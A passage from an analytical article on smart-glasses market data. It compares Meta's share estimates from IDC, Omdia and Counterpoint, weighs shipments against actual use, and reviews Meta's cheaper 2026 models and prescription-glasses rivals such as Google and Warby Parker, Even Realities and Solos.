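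| Research firm | Period | Products counted | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Smart glasses and headsets | 72.2% |
| IDC | First quarter of 2026 | Smart glasses and headsets | 69.2% |
| IDC | Second quarter of 2026 | Headsets and glasses with displays | 45.7% |
| Omdia | 2025 | AI glasses | 85.2% |
| Omdia | First half of 2026 | AI glasses | 81.3% |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | AI glasses without displays | 94% |

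Shipments of Quest headsets dropped by 42.3% in 2025, which pulled down Meta's total in IDC's combined figure, so the fall in that figure does not necessarily mean that Meta's glasses are losing ground to competitors. But Omdia's figures, which leave out headsets and are a better guide to competition in glasses, also show a decline, of about 4 percentage points.

Different definitions do not explain why Omdia's figures show shipments falling in the first half of 2026 while Counterpoint's show them rising. Omdia put shipments at 8.7 million pairs in 2025 and 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, up 127% on a year earlier. These figures imply shipments of about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025 and 6.85 million in the second, followed by a 39% fall after the Christmas season. Counterpoint found that shipments of glasses without displays, which make up 96% of its total, rose by 22%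 from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

EssilorLuxottica's own results fit Omdia's figures better than Counterpoint's. Counterpoint estimated that Meta's shipments in this category grew by 260% in the first half of 2026, to 3.6 times the earlier level, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Essilux* reported that the company's sales of AI glasses doubled. Both could be true only if revenue per pair had fallen by about 44% or a great many pairs were still in warehouses and shops.

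### Shipped, sold and still in use

Counterpoint counts glasses shipped to retailers, not glasses bought by customers, according to heise online's *Smart Glasses*. The difference matters most around a launch, because shops need stock before they can sell. Counterpoint attributed some of Meta's growth in the first half of 2026 to cheaper Meta-branded glasses, although those went on sale only a week before the half-year ended.

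If 20,000 shops each kept 20 pairs of AI glasses in stock, 400,000 pairs would have shipped without reaching a customer, equal to almost 6% of the number EssilorLuxottica said it sold in 2025. That sales figure may also include some unsold stock, because the company supplies independent opticians too and earns revenue when they buy the glasses, before any customer does.

Neither figure measures how many people keep using the glasses. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal document, that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs of Ray-Ban Stories, the predecessor of Ray-Ban Meta, but that only about 27,000 people used them each month, equal to 9% of the pairs sold. This shows that sales can far exceed use, but the 9% is a poor estimate for today's glasses because Ray-Ban Stories had no comparable AI assistant.

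Prescription glasses make active use harder to define. Someone may wear a Blayzer every day to correct their vision but never say "Hey Meta", or leave the battery flat for weeks. Counting that person as an active user would overstate the product's success. Counting only conversations with Meta AI would miss people who use the glasses for calls and music.

Meta could test its commercial case by reporting what share of prescription and non-prescription owners still use the camera, audio or assistant at least weekly one year after purchase. Prescription owners might use these features more only because people who spend several hundred dollars on lenses were keener to begin with. Tracking the same people before and after they had prescription lenses fitted would remove much of that bias.

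### Cheaper and newer glasses since March

The Optics Styles faced competition from Meta's own range within three months. On 23 June, Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched Meta Glasses from $299, in three styles with support for prescription lenses. EssilorLuxottica's chief executive, Francesco Milleri, described them as a way to reach "more price-sensitive consumers", according to PYMNTS's *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet On $299 Smart Glasses* (2026). The new glasses have an action button like the one on the Optics Styles, and the Adventurer model also has the Optics Styles' fit adjustments.

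In September, Meta launched Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 from $449, $70 more than Gen 2 at launch. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*, lists a slimmer frame, up to nine hours of battery life, six microphones and temple tips that a professional can adjust. The Optics Styles already had six microphones and adjustable tips, so the main gains over them are an extra hour of battery life and a starting price $50 lower. Gangwar does not mention changeable nose pads or wider-opening hinges on Gen 3, and the Gen 3 Aviator takes a narrower range of prescriptions.

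Meta announced a $249 version of the Adventurer at the same time, for sale from 23 October. It comes with a plug-in case, which suggests the case cannot recharge the glasses away from a socket. That would be a drawback for someone who needs two charging breaks a day. But the price is half that of an Optics frame. The Gadgeteer found that progressive lenses for standard Ray-Ban Meta frames cost up to $210, and even with lenses at that price, the pair would cost $459.

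The Optics Styles stayed on sale alongside the cheaper glasses at first. PYMNTS listed them among the companies' existing products in June, and Meta's British website still had a page for them in August. Their last well-documented American price is the original $499, and their price and availability in December are unconfirmed. They are still a sensible choice for someone who wants the Ray-Ban design with all three fit adjustments, but their advantage is much narrower than it was in March.

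IDC expects the average price of glasses without displays to keep falling, from an estimated $376 in 2026 to $229 by 2030. If that is right, Meta will increasingly have to rely on fit and brand to justify charging $499 for an optical frame.

### Rivals for prescription buyers

Google is the rival most likely to challenge Meta in opticians' shops. KSL reported in October that Google's Gemini glasses were due by the end of 2026, but gave no price. Google is working with Warby Parker, an American optical chain, which said in 2025 that their glasses would take prescription lenses. Warby Parker designs its own frames and had roughly 300 shops that year, so it is a similar partner to EssilorLuxottica, though far smaller.

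Even Realities already sells prescription smart glasses, partly through opticians. Its G2 cost $599 before prescription lenses when it launched in November 2025. The G2 has a display but no camera, so it suits a different buyer than Meta's prescription Ray-Bans do.

Solos accepts stronger prescriptions than Meta, such as -13.00 or +8.00. Few people need lenses that strong, so the wider range is unlikely to threaten Meta's sales. But it matters more to those people than price or choice of shop.
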